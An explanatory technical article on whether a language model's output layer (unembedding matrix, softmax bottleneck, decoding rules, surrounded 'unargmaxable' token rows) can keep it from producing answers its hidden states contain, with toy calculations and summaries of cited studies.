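# Does the output layer stop language models from saying what they know? Unembedding, the softmax bottleneck and decoding

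## How does a hidden state become words, and where could an answer be lost?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match words, but a German title used as an example in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) has 12 words and 27 tokens. To write, the system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

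Between the text and the probabilities, the network computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which researchers can examine directly. Sometimes they find the correct answer there even though the model writes a wrong one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which a classifier on the hidden states ranked the correct answer first, but the model did not write it once in 1,000 attempts.

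One place an answer could be lost is in the final steps that produce text, which are simple compared with the rest of the network. A matrix multiplication turns the hidden state into scores, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a rule chooses a token.

### From a question to its first answer token

Take a question from the same textbook: who wrote *The Origin of Species*? The prompt ends with "A:", so that an answer should come next. The system cuts the prompt into tokens and swaps each one for a vector of d numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position, partly by drawing on the positions before it. After a final rescaling, the vector at the last position, the one for "A:", is the hidden state $h$. Whatever the model has worked out about Darwin can affect the next token only through those d numbers. (Vectors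 at earlier positions still matter later, because the layers draw on them again when they process the next token.)

The unembedding matrix $W$ turns the hidden state $h$ into scores. It has one row of $d$ numbers, $w_v$, for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product of $w_v$ and $h$, which is calculated by multiplying their numbers pair by pair and adding up the results.

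$$\ell_v = w_v \cdot h, \qquad \text{or for all tokens at once,} \qquad \ell = Wh$$

A token scores high when $h$ points in roughly the direction of its row of $W$. In many models, the rows of $W$ also serve as the tokens' input vectors.

The matrix has far more rows than columns. In models of seven to nine billion parameters, a common size in research, d is about 4,000, while the vocabulary size V runs from about 32,000 to 256,000. The ratio is smaller in bigger models, but V is still much larger than d. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give d = 16,384 and V = 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly eight scores for every number in $h$.

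Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{\ell_u}}$$

The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them. The ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, the margin:

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\ell_a - \ell_b}, \qquad \ell_a - \ell_b = h \cdot (w_a - w_b)$$

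So the gap between two answer tokens' logits depends on $h$ only along one direction, the difference between their unembedding rows. Moving $h$ at right angles to that direction leaves the gap unchanged.

The output layer ends with the softmax, and a decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely tokens. Beam search extends several partial texts at once. If the rule picks "Charles", the system appends it to the prompt and the network computes a hidden state at that position. "Darwin" should now be by far the most probable token.

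An answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a question $q$ therefore has a probability that is a product, by the chain rule:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

If "Charles" has probability 0.55 and "Darwin" has probability 0.9 after "Charles", the answer "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495. Since no later probability can exceed one, the full answer can't be more probable than its first word.

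### The same steps with two dimensions and three tokens

Suppose d = 2, the hidden state after "A:" is $h = (2, 1)$, and the vocabulary holds only "Charles", "Alfred" and "The". (Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, so "Alfred" is a plausible start to a wrong answer.)

| Token | Row of W | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | (1, 0.5) | 1×2 + 0.5×1 = 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.55 |
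| Alfred | (0.5, 1) | 0.5×2 + 1×1 = 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.33 |
| The | (1, −1) | 1×2 − 1×1 = 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.12 |

Greedy decoding picks "Charles". Sampling picks it a little more than half the time.

If the hidden state moves to (3, 2), the logits of "Charles" and "Alfred" become 4.0 and 3.5. The margin is still 0.5 because the state moved along the direction (1, 1), which is at right angles to the difference between the two rows, (0.5, −0.5). If the earlier layers had recorded the book's author along (1, 1), anyone inspecting $h$ could read it, but it would not affect the choice between "Charles" and "Alfred". If the state moves to (1, 2) instead, "Alfred" has the higher logit, 2.5 to 2.0.

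The toy model also shows that multiplying by $W$ need not destroy information. We can recover $h = (2, 1)$ from the logits 2.5 and 2.0 by solving two equations for the two unknowns. The same holds for a real model whenever the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, which is possible because there are far more logits than numbers in $h$. Information in the hidden state can therefore survive in the full list of logits without affecting which answer token scores highest.

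### What probes and the logit lens measure

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on hidden states. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a probe that predicts from a translation network's hidden states whether the input is English or French. During training, the probe's predictions are repeatedly compared with the correct answers, and its parameters are adjusted to reduce the error. If the hidden states contain no information about the language, the error stays high. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors.

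A successful probe shows that a simple function can extract the fact, but not that the network itself ever does so. Hidden states also hold a lot of information that no answer needs. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three models pictures of simple shapes and asked for a one-word answer on whether, for example, a blue sphere was present. Probes on the hidden states recovered almost everything about the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of objects that the question never mentioned. The logits for "yes" and "no" carried mainly information relevant to the reply, such as whether noise had spoiled the image. With more logits, the probe could also recover the sphere's material and size, much as the toy model's algebra would suggest.

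*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between *available* and *natively expressed* information. Information is available when a linear probe can decode it from the hidden state, and natively expressed when the model's own unembedding matrix gives the correct answer the higher logit. The probe-generation gap is the amount by which a probe's accuracy exceeds that of the model's own generated answers. This gap also depends on decoding, which happens after the logits are computed.

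The logit lens needs no training. It takes the hidden state $h_\ell$ from some intermediate layer $\ell$, applies the model's final rescaling, and multiplies by $W$ as if that layer were the last:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W \,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The result is a ranking of tokens at every layer. In an illustration from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a twelve-layer model processes the sequence A B C A B. The token C enters the top 20 at layer 6 and ranks first at the end.

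But intermediate layers need not store information in the format that $W$ decodes. In two small models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens often returned the *input* token as its top prediction in more than half of the layers. The paper proposes the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer before applying $W$. With either lens, a token that leads at layer 10 may lose to another by the last layer, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, and information that later layers depend on may never appear as a top token.

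### Where an answer could drop out

The logits are a function of $h$, and the chosen token is a function of the logits (plus a random draw, if the rule samples). Neither step can add information about the correct answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, write this as a chain of inequalities. With $Z$ for the correct answer, $S$ for the logits of the candidate answers and $\hat{Z}$ for the candidate with the highest logit,

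$$H(Z \mid h) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat{Z})$$

where $H(Z \mid \cdot)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once one has seen the quantity after the bar. A probe that beats the model's top choice shows a gap between the two ends of the chain. It does not locate the gap, and there are several candidates.

First, $W$ may be unable to express the answer. It computes V scores from a hidden state of only d numbers, so some combinations of scores are impossible whatever the earlier layers compute. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. In the most extreme case, no hidden state can give a particular token the highest score.

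An answer may also be lost when $W$ can express it but doesn't read the direction that holds it, as with the direction (1, 1) above. This happened early in the training of Pythia-1B, a small open model, which He and colleagues gave the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". After 1,000 training steps, its hidden state favoured the wrong verb, "is", when decoded with the unembedding matrix from that step. The same hidden state favoured "are" when decoded with the matrix from the end of training.

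An answer can also be lost when the logits carry it but a bias favors one token regardless of the question. Ravulapalli and Chadha construct a simple example. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the hidden state equal $Z$, and let the logits for "0" and "1" be 0 and $Z - 2$. The second logit is then −2 or −1, so the model always answers "0" and is wrong half the time. A probe on the hidden state gives the correct answer in all of those cases, but the second logit also reveals it, and adding 1.5 to that logit would make the model always correct.

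They also tried to find out which situation a real model is in. Each prompt listed six entities, each paired with a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity's task. On 193 prompts that the fully trained Pythia-1.4B got wrong, a decoder they trained on the final hidden state identified the right task 14.0% of the time, and one trained on the candidate logits did so 18.1% of the time. These results give no sign that information is lost between $h$ and the logits, but the evidence is weak because the decoders had only 20 training examples per task and both scores are close to the one in six expected from guessing among the listed tasks.

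An answer of more than one token can also be lost if decoding selects a different first token. "Darwin" could be nearly certain after "Charles", but that probability matters only once "Charles" is in the text. If decoding selects "Alfred" instead, the next hidden state depends on text that already contains "Alfred", and the likely continuation is "Russel".

Tokenization can also interfere with an answer. "Charles Darwin", "Darwin" and "The naturalist Charles Darwin" are the same answer, but they begin with different tokens, so the answer's probability is divided among them. The tokenizer may also split a rare name into fragments, and many other names may begin with the same fragment.

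The decoding rule can also lose an answer. Suppose the correct answer starts with a token of probability 0.33 and continues with near certainty, while another first token has probability 0.55 and leads to two equally likely answers. The correct answer then has a total probability of about 0.33, and each of the others about 0.28. Greedy decoding still picks the 0.55 token and never computes what would have followed the correct one. A sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens can even remove an answer from the possible outputs.

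### The answer may not be in that hidden state

All of these accounts assume that $h$ contains the answer when the model must begin writing it. It may not, and a successful probe often doesn't settle this because it was applied to a different hidden state.

Many probes read a middle layer, and their results can't stand in for a measurement of $h$. In Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that by the end of training a probe on the best layer was about 32 percentage points more accurate than one on the last layer, though the last layer may still hold the information in a form that a linear probe handles badly. Later layers can also suppress an answer that earlier layers favoured, in which case the answer is lost before the output layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies models that miscount the letters in words, and uses the logit lens to look for the point in the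 network where the correct count loses out to a wrong one.

Other probes use more text than the model has when it starts its answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on hidden states for a question together with a proposed answer. Such a state can contain enough information to recognise that "Charles Darwin" fits the question. To answer, the model has to produce the name from the state after "A:" without being given a candidate, and a network could well recognise the right answer but fail to produce it.

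A probe for correctness may also be picking up something other than the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared such a probe with predictions based only on features of the prompt, such as the question's category. Using the hidden state improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points across all items, which was within the noise. The paper notes that correctness is a relation between the output and the world, and a model need not represent it. The probe predicted whether an answer would be right, not what the right answer was, so the result does not show that the right answers are missing from hidden states. It does mean that a probe can score well by telling easy questions from hard ones.

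To show that the output layer loses an answer, an experiment has to probe the final hidden state at the position just before the answer and compare the result with the logits that $W$ computes from that same state.

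## Which predictions are out of reach for a narrow output layer?

If the softmax bottleneck prevented a model from producing correct answers, that alone would explain why the model fails to write the information in its hidden states. Whether this happens depends on which probabilities the bottleneck affects.

### The softmax bottleneck theorem

The Darwin example runs into the limit as soon as it has a fourth token. With d = 2 and the three tokens used so far, some hidden state produces any three positive probabilities that sum to one. Now add "Darwin", another way to begin the correct answer, and give it the row (0.5, −0.5). The rows for "Charles" and "Darwin" then add up to (1.5, 0), and so do the rows for "Alfred" and "The". Taking the dot product with $h$ preserves this equality, so the two pairs of logits have the same sum for every hidden state. Their log-probabilities do too, because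 the softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit. In every context, therefore,

$$P(\text{Charles})\,P(\text{Darwin}) = P(\text{Alfred})\,P(\text{The})$$

No hidden state can make "Charles" and "Darwin" both more probable than the other two, even though the right answer can begin with either. A hidden state can still give one word nearly all the probability. For example, lengthening $h$ from (2, 1) to (20, 10) gives "Charles" a probability of 99.3%.

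Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, proved the general version. Take N contexts and stack their hidden states as the rows of an N × d matrix $H$. The logits for all contexts form the matrix $HW^\top$. Each of its rows is a combination of the same d vectors, the columns of $W$, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d. To get log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts one number from each row, the logarithm of that row's denominator:

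$$\log P_{\text{model}} = HW^\top - z\,\mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad z_i = \log \sum_v e^{w_v \cdot h_i}$$

Every row of the model's matrix of log-probabilities is a linear combination of the d columns of $W$ and the all-ones vector, so the matrix has rank at most d + 1.

Let $A$ be the matrix of true log-probabilities, which exists if every token has nonzero probability in every context. If $A$ has rank above d + 1, the model's matrix cannot equal it, and the model gives the wrong distribution in at least one context. Adding layers doesn't help, because this holds for any $H$ the earlier layers could produce.

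The same limit means that at least V − d − 1 independent equations like the one above hold in every context. For Llama 3.1 405B, with d = 16,384 and V = 128,000, that is at least 111,615 equations.

Yang and colleagues thought that language needs a higher rank, though they conceded that a rigorous proof may be impossible because nobody has the true distribution. One of their arguments is that small changes of context shift predictions in very specific ways. For example, "Korea" is likely after "north" in a news article on international politics but unlikely in a textbook on US domestic history. They suggested that the true rank could be as high as V, whereas models at the time had a d of a few hundred.

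But the theorem shows only that some context has some error, not how large the error is or which tokens it affects. The toy equation is restrictive because it ties together just four tokens. If the rows of $W$ have no coincidental relations of this kind, a hidden state can set the probability ratios among any d + 1 tokens freely, and the smallest group tied by an equation has d + 2 tokens, or 4,098 when d = 4,096. In most contexts nearly all of those tokens are very improbable, so the model can satisfy the equation by adjusting probabilities that hardly matter.

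### Output layers with a higher rank

Yang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the mixture of softmaxes. The network computes K hidden states for the same context, passes each through the same $W$ and its own softmax, and averages the resulting probabilities with weights $\pi_k$ that also depend on the context:

$$P(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \frac{e^{w_v \cdot h_k}}{\sum_u e^{w_u \cdot h_k}}$$

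The d + 1 bound on rank does not apply to a mixture of softmaxes, because the logarithm of a sum is not linear in the logits. On Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000, a mixture of 15 softmaxes produced log-probabilities of rank 9,981, compared with rank 400 for an ordinary softmax with d = 400.

Predictions also improved, as measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Perplexity fell from 57.3 to 54.4 on Penn Treebank and from 65.8 to 61.5 on WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. It fell most on the much larger 1B Word dataset, from 42.8 to 37.1, so the typical probability of the actual next token rose by about 15%. The models compared had similar numbers of parameters, but the mixture took two to three times as long to train in most settings.

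To test whether rank was the reason, Yang and colleagues built a control that averages the K hidden states before a single softmax. It has the same number of parameters as the mixture, but its rank can't exceed d, and it did worse on both small corpora. They also found no gain from the mixture on text split into single characters, where V is so small that the rank limit disappears.

Their other results fit the rank explanation less well. With only three softmaxes, the mixture had a rank of 6,467 on Penn Treebank, but its perplexity of 58.6 was slightly worse than the 57.6 of the control, which had a rank of 280.

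Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, tried to raise the rank without a mixture or any extra parameters. The softmax is limited because the logarithm of $e^{z}$ is just $z$, which leaves the logits' linear structure intact. Sigsoftmax multiplies each exponential by a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, before dividing by the sum:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}\sigma(\ell_v)}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}\sigma(\ell_u)}$$

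The logarithm of the numerator is $2\ell_v - \log(1+e^{\ell_v})$, which is not linear in $\ell_v$. Kanai and colleagues compared this function with several others, including one that uses the sigmoid alone and one that uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The table gives their ranks and perplexities on test text before dynamic evaluation, a further step in which the model keeps learning from the text it is being tested on.

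| Output function | Rank, Penn Treebank | Perplexity | Rank, WikiText-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 402 | 57.0 | 402 | 64.7 |
| Sigmoid only | 1,304 | 56.4 | 463 | 68.2 |
| Sigsoftmax | 4,640 | 56.6 | 5,465 | 64.2 |
| ReLU | 8,243 | 1,240 | 31,400 | 593 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,980 | 54.7 | 12,093 | 61.4 |
| Mixture of sigsoftmaxes | 9,986 | 54.6 | 19,834 | 61.1 |

Sigsoftmax raised the rank more than tenfold on both corpora and lowered perplexity by about half a point, which on Penn Treebank is within the variation between training runs. With dynamic evaluation, the gap grew to 1.3 points on Penn Treebank (49.2 against 50.5) but narrowed slightly on WikiText-2, to 0.4. The ReLU version had a very high rank, but its training was so numerically unstable that it was useless. The mixtures did clearly better than the single functions. Their higher rank may well have contributed,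 but they also differ in architecture and settings, so these numbers don't isolate its effect.

For lost answers, the more basic difference between the two remedies is that only a mixture can change how a given $W$ and $h$ rank the tokens. Sigsoftmax always gives a higher probability to a higher logit, so it ranks them exactly as the softmax does, and substituting it in a finished model would leave every greedy choice unchanged. For a mixture, suppose one softmax gives "Charles" 0.4, "Alfred" 0.5 and "The" 0.1, and another gives "Charles" 0.4, "Alfred" 0.1 and "The" 0.5. Both rank "Charles" second, but an equal average puts it first, with 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others.

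Neither remedy has replaced the ordinary softmax. The recent architectures that Godey and Artzi (2026) discuss in *Lost in Backpropagation* all end in a single matrix and a softmax.

### Two dimensions are enough to put any token first

Godey and Artzi also prove that the rank limit need not affect the most probable token at all. Their construction needs only d = 2. Place the V rows of $W$ at different points on a circle of radius one. To make token $v$ the most probable, point the hidden state at its row:

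$$h = \alpha\, w_v, \qquad \ell_v = \alpha, \qquad \ell_u = \alpha \cos\theta_{uv}$$

Here $\theta_{uv}$ is the angle between the rows for $u$ and $v$. The cosine is below one for every token except $v$, so $v$ has the highest logit for any positive $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is zero, all tokens have probability 1/V. As $\alpha$ grows, the probability of $v$ rises continuously towards one. The most probable token in any distribution has a probability of at least 1/V, so for each context some $\alpha$ matches the right token's probability as closely as one likes. In principle, greedy decoding could therefore always pick the right token from a hidden state of two numbers, whatever the vocabulary size.

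This is only an existence proof, and such a model could not be built in practice. If 128,000 rows are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours are 2π/128,000 radians apart, about 0.00005. The margin between the top token and either neighbour is

$$\alpha(1 - \cos\theta) \approx \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{2\pi}{V}\right)^2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-9}\,\alpha$$

To give one token a probability of 99%, $h$ would need a length of about 4.4 billion. Even at that length, 32-bit arithmetic could not distinguish the two logits, because it keeps about seven significant digits and the logits agree in the first eight.

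With thousands of dimensions the problem goes away. Suppose the 128,000 rows still have length one but point in random directions in a space with d = 4,096. Random directions in such a space are nearly at right angles, with dot products of typically about 1/64. Even the row closest to $w_v$ has a dot product with it of only about 0.07, so the margin over the nearest rival is about 0.93$\alpha$ instead of a billionth of $\alpha$. With $h = \alpha w_v$ as before,

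$$P(v) \approx \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + V e^{\alpha^2/2d}}$$

where the second term in the denominator is the combined weight of all the other tokens, with an allowance for the random scatter of their logits. This reaches 99% when $h$ has a length of about 16.4. Trained rows are neither random nor all of the same length, so the figure only indicates the scale. It does indicate that a model of ordinary width has plenty of room to put a single token far ahead. Training may still fail to find a suitable $W$ and $h$, and Godey and Artzi's main concern is how the output layer weakens the training signal.

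### How many top tokens can be right at once?

When a question has several acceptable answers, or one answer has several possible first tokens, a good model should give each suitable token its share of the probability, so getting one token right is not enough. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, ask how many of the highest probabilities an output layer can get right if errors in the rest don't matter. They prove that even a randomly chosen $W$ can produce accurate probabilities for the top $m$ tokens, for rather large $m$. Their experiments on random matrices and matrices from trained models support this. They therefore question whether the bottleneck significantly limits large language models.

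Some linear algebra makes the result plausible. Choose m tokens, let $W_S$ contain their m rows, and decide which logits $\ell_S$ they should have. When m is smaller than d and the rows are linearly independent, many hidden states satisfy $W_S h = \ell_S$. The shortest of them is

$$h = W_S^\top (W_S W_S^\top)^{-1} \ell_S$$

The chosen tokens now have exactly the right ratios, so the method can fail only if one of the other V − m tokens also gets a high logit. If all m tokens should have logit $\alpha$ and the rows are random, the other logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about $\alpha\sqrt{m/(d-m)}$. For ten tokens and d = 4,096, that is about 5% of $\alpha$, and a hidden state of length 45 is enough for the ten to share 99% of the probability. A hundred tokens need a length of about 145. Somewhere below 200 tokens the method starts to fail, because a few of the 128,000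 logits will be as high as those of the chosen tokens. A better choice of $h$ might work for more tokens.

There is also a limit that holds for every choice of $W$. The probability ratios among m tokens are determined by m − 1 independent numbers, and the hidden state has only d, so every combination of ratios is possible only if m is at most d + 1. Basri and Jacobs derive separate upper bounds on how many probabilities a trained matrix can specify.

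Trained matrices could be worse than random ones. In the toy model, four rows that formed a parallelogram caused the problem, and the rows of related words may come close to forming one. Godey and Artzi cite a 2022 paper by Chang and McallumCallum, who showed that a single hidden state can't be close to all the possible next words at once, which puts some distributions with several peaks out of reach. So when there are two acceptable answers, the arrangement of a few rows can matter more than the rank. Basri and Jacobs's tests on trained matrices count against the idea that training generally makes the top of the distribution inaccurate, though they don't rule out problems with some groups of tokens.

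Researchers still describe the bottleneck as a practical problem. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), for example, cites four papers as having shown that it partly limits what models can express in practice. One of them, by Basri and Jacobs, mostly suggests that it doesn't.

Even when a suitable hidden state exists, the network has to be able to compute it. The formula above inverts a matrix that is different for every set of tokens. *neural networks learn bloom filters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that trained networks do anything like this, and describes training a tiny network to see what it would do instead. The network received a random set of tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width, and had to give those tokens equal probability and all others almost none.

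The toy model learned a scheme that resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. Each token has its own small group of dimensions. The hidden state turns on all the dimensions that belong to the chosen tokens, and a token gets the top score only if every dimension in its group is on. The scheme never leaves out a chosen token. Its typical error, which was rare, is to include an extra token because the chosen tokens together turn on all of its dimensions. So at least in a toy setting, ordinary training can find a way to control which tokens share the top score through a narrow layer. The author notes that there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters.

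### How much rank do trained models use?

If the rank limit constrained trained models, we would expect their logits to use all the available rank. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured the rank of a larger matrix that covers continuations as well as single next tokens. Each row corresponds to a "history", such as the first part of a passage. Each column pairs a "future", which is text appended to the history, with a candidate for the token that follows it. Each entry is the candidate's logit, shifted so that the logits in each context average zero. They used up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, with 50 likely candidates for each future.

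The softmax bottleneck limits the columns of any one future to a rank of about d, but this matrix as a whole could still have a high rank. Different futures could use different combinations of the histories, so the total rank could grow with every future added.

In practice the matrix had approximately low rank. Golowich and colleagues split it into a sum of rank-one pieces and found that the size of the i-th piece falls off roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ was slightly above one half in most of the models they tested, including 0.536 for OLMo-7B, an open model. When $\alpha$ is above one half, a fixed rank approximates the matrix to a given accuracy however large the matrix becomes. When it is below one half, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size. An untrained OLMo-1B had an exponent of 0.374, which is below one half, so the low rank comes from training,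 and in that model it appeared early.

However, with an exponent so close to the threshold, the singular values decline slowly. If the power law held exactly at 0.536 for a matrix with 10,000 rows, the best approximation of rank 500 would still miss nearly a quarter of the sum of squared entries. The logits are simpler than their number suggests, but many small components remain, and they may contain details that matter for a particular fact.

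The result also can't settle Yang and colleagues' question about language itself, because every entry comes from a model whose own output layer has the rank limit. The true distribution could be more complicated than any of these models' predictions.

### Where the errors end up

If the output layer can't match the whole distribution, training should leave the errors on rare tokens. Training raises the probability of the tokens that actually occur, so a mistake about a common token increases the loss much more than a mistake about a rare one. Suppose 1,000 rare tokens each have a true probability of one in ten million, and the model gives each of them ten times that. The average loss rises by about 0.0007. If the model instead swaps the probabilities of "Charles" and "Alfred", 0.55 and 0.33, the loss rises by about 0.11, more than 160 times as much.

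Errors of this kind barely affect greedy decoding. They matter more for sampling, which occasionally picks one of the thousands of tokens that should have had almost no chance. Truncated sampling partly compensates for this.

The rank limit may also distort predictions when very many tokens are plausible. Thousands of names could follow "Her first name was", each with its own frequency, and a model with d = 4,096 may be unable to get all their ratios right. Answering who wrote *The Origin of Species* is much easier because it only requires a high probability for one token, or for a handful if the answer can begin in several ways. If a model of ordinary width wrongly puts "Alfred" first, the rank limit is therefore unlikely to be the cause. The rows of $W$ and the hidden state that the model learned are more likely causes. Some arrangements of rows leave a token that no hidden state can put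 first.

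## Are there tokens a model can never rank first?

An output layer can prevent a token from ever ranking first, whatever hidden state the earlier layers compute. This happens when other rows of $W$ surround the token's row, so that one of them always has a larger dot product with the hidden state.

### Why a surrounded row always loses

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Any point inside the hull is a weighted average of the points at its corners, with weights that sum to one and are never negative. So if the row for token $t$ lies inside the hull of the other rows,

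$$w_t = \sum_i a_i w_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

Taking the dot product with any hidden state $h$ carries the average over to the logits:

$$\ell_t = \sum_i a_i \ell_i \le \max_i \ell_i$$

An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so at least one other token always scores at least as high as $t$. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) named the effect for the way the surrounding words take probability that the context should give to the word inside. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) calls such a token unargmaxable, after argmax, the operation that picks the option with the highest score.

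If a token's row is at a corner of the hull, however, some direction of $h$ ranks that token first, and lengthening $h$ in that direction moves the token's probability towards one.

Suppose d = 2 and "Charles", "Alfred" and "The" have the rows (1, 0), (−1/2, 0.866) and (−1/2, −0.866), which form a triangle around the origin. "Darwin" has the row (0, 0), the average of the other three. Its logit is therefore always 0, and the other logits always add up to 0. The exponentials of three numbers that add up to 0 sum to at least 3, so

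$$P(\text{Darwin}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2} + e^{\ell_3}} \le \frac{1}{4}$$

"Darwin" reaches a probability of 25% only when $h$ is zero and all four tokens tie. At $h = (2, 0)$ its probability is 11%, and it falls towards zero as $h$ gets longer in any direction. By the same reasoning, a token whose row is the equal average of $k$ other rows can never have a probability above $1/(k+1)$.

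If the row for "Darwin" is moved to (−1, 0), "Darwin" has the highest logit at $h = (-2, 0)$, with a probability of 57%. Each of the other tokens still ranks first when $h$ points toward its row. The vocabulary and the number of dimensions haven't changed. Four tokens have 24 possible rankings, and an output layer with d = 2 and no bias can produce 12 of them. Grivas and colleagues explain that this number depends on V, d and whether there is a bias, while the values in $W$ determine which rankings are possible. In the first arrangement, none of the 12 possible rankings puts "Darwin" first.

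The rank limit is separate from the restriction on which tokens can rank first. The four rows that formed a parallelogram in the previous section were all corners, so each of their tokens could rank first, even though the rank limit tied their probabilities together.

The problem arises only when the rows differ in length. Su Jianlin (2022), in *Does Your Language Model Have "Unpredictable Words"?*, notes that if all rows have the same length and no two are identical, every token can rank first, as with the rows on a circle in the previous section. In the triangle example, "Darwin" never ranks first because its row is shorter than the others.

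More dimensions also make it harder to surround a row. Four tokens are a lot for two dimensions, but Su argues that even 40,000 are not many for 200. Grivas and colleagues drew random weights for 10,000 tokens and expected no unargmaxable tokens above about 30 dimensions.

### Stolen probability in small models

Trained rows are not random, so Demeter and colleagues looked for surrounded, or interior, words in trained models. They trained an AWD-LSTM, a type of recurrent network common before transformers, and a mixture of softmaxes on WikiText-2, with d = 50, 100 and 200. Exact hull calculations were too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate method that rules out directions in which another word must win and classes a word as interior if no direction remains. In a ten-dimensional test, the method found 68% of the interior words, and nearly all the words it classed as interior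 were correct.

They then recorded each word's highest probability anywhere in the training text, which they used because they wanted to test what the models could express rather than how well they generalised. The table gives the average of these maximums for the top 500 words in each group. It also includes a trigram model, which predicts a word from counts of how often it follows the previous two words. This model doesn't use dot products, so stolen probability doesn't affect it.

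| Model | d | Words classed as interior | Interior | Trigram | Non-interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 20.7% | 44.3% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 15.6% | 89.2% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 12.5% | 99.0% |
| Mixture | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 16.8% | 76.5% |
| Mixture | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 92.9% |
| Mixture | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 30.9% | 97.3% |

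The AWD-LSTM almost never gave its interior words a substantial probability, even in text it had trained on. For the mixture, the disadvantage was gone by d = 200, where interior words did better than under the trigram model. The falling counts of interior words are weaker evidence that the effect fades, because Demeter and colleagues adjusted the method's angle setting for each model to find at least 1,000 such words.

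The last row of the table also casts doubt on the classification. Leaving aside the models' small bias terms, a word that always scores below some other word can't have a probability above 50%, even when several softmaxes are averaged. An average of 40% across the 500 words would be improbably close to that limit. It is more likely that some of the words were not interior.

Short rows alone don't explain the low probabilities. In the mixture with d = 100, the interior words had rows of length 1.4 to 2.6 and reached 1.4% on average. Non-interior words with rows in the same range reached 4.1%.

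To estimate how much this limit hurts prediction, Demeter and colleagues added the trigram's predictions, with a weight of 20%, to that mixture in contexts that had preceded an interior word in training. Perplexity on interior words in the test text fell from 645.6 to 306.7, but overall perplexity fell only from 67.4 to 67.0. Some of the gain on interior words may come from the trigram predicting rare words well in general.

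### An exact test of 150 models

Grivas and colleagues replaced the approximation with an exact test and allowed for a bias. Some output layers add a constant $b_v$ to each token's logit, so that $\ell_v = w_v \cdot h + b_v$. A bias can let a surrounded token rank first, but only when the hidden state is short. In the triangle example, let "Darwin" have a bias of 0.5 and the others none. "Darwin" then ranks first when $h$ is zero. But the highest of the other three logits is always at least half the length of $h$, so once that length exceeds 1, "Darwin" can't rank first, whatever direction $h$ points.

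Because the length of $h$ matters when there is a bias, the exact test limits each of its coordinates to between −100 and 100. It then looks for the largest ball of hidden states in which token $t$ beats every rival. This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve:

$$\text{maximise } r \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_i - w_t)\cdot h + r\,\lVert w_i - w_t \rVert \le b_t - b_i \quad \text{for all } i \ne t$$

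If a solution with positive $r$ exists, the token can rank first, and $r$ shows how much room it has. Otherwise, the token is unargmaxable within those limits.

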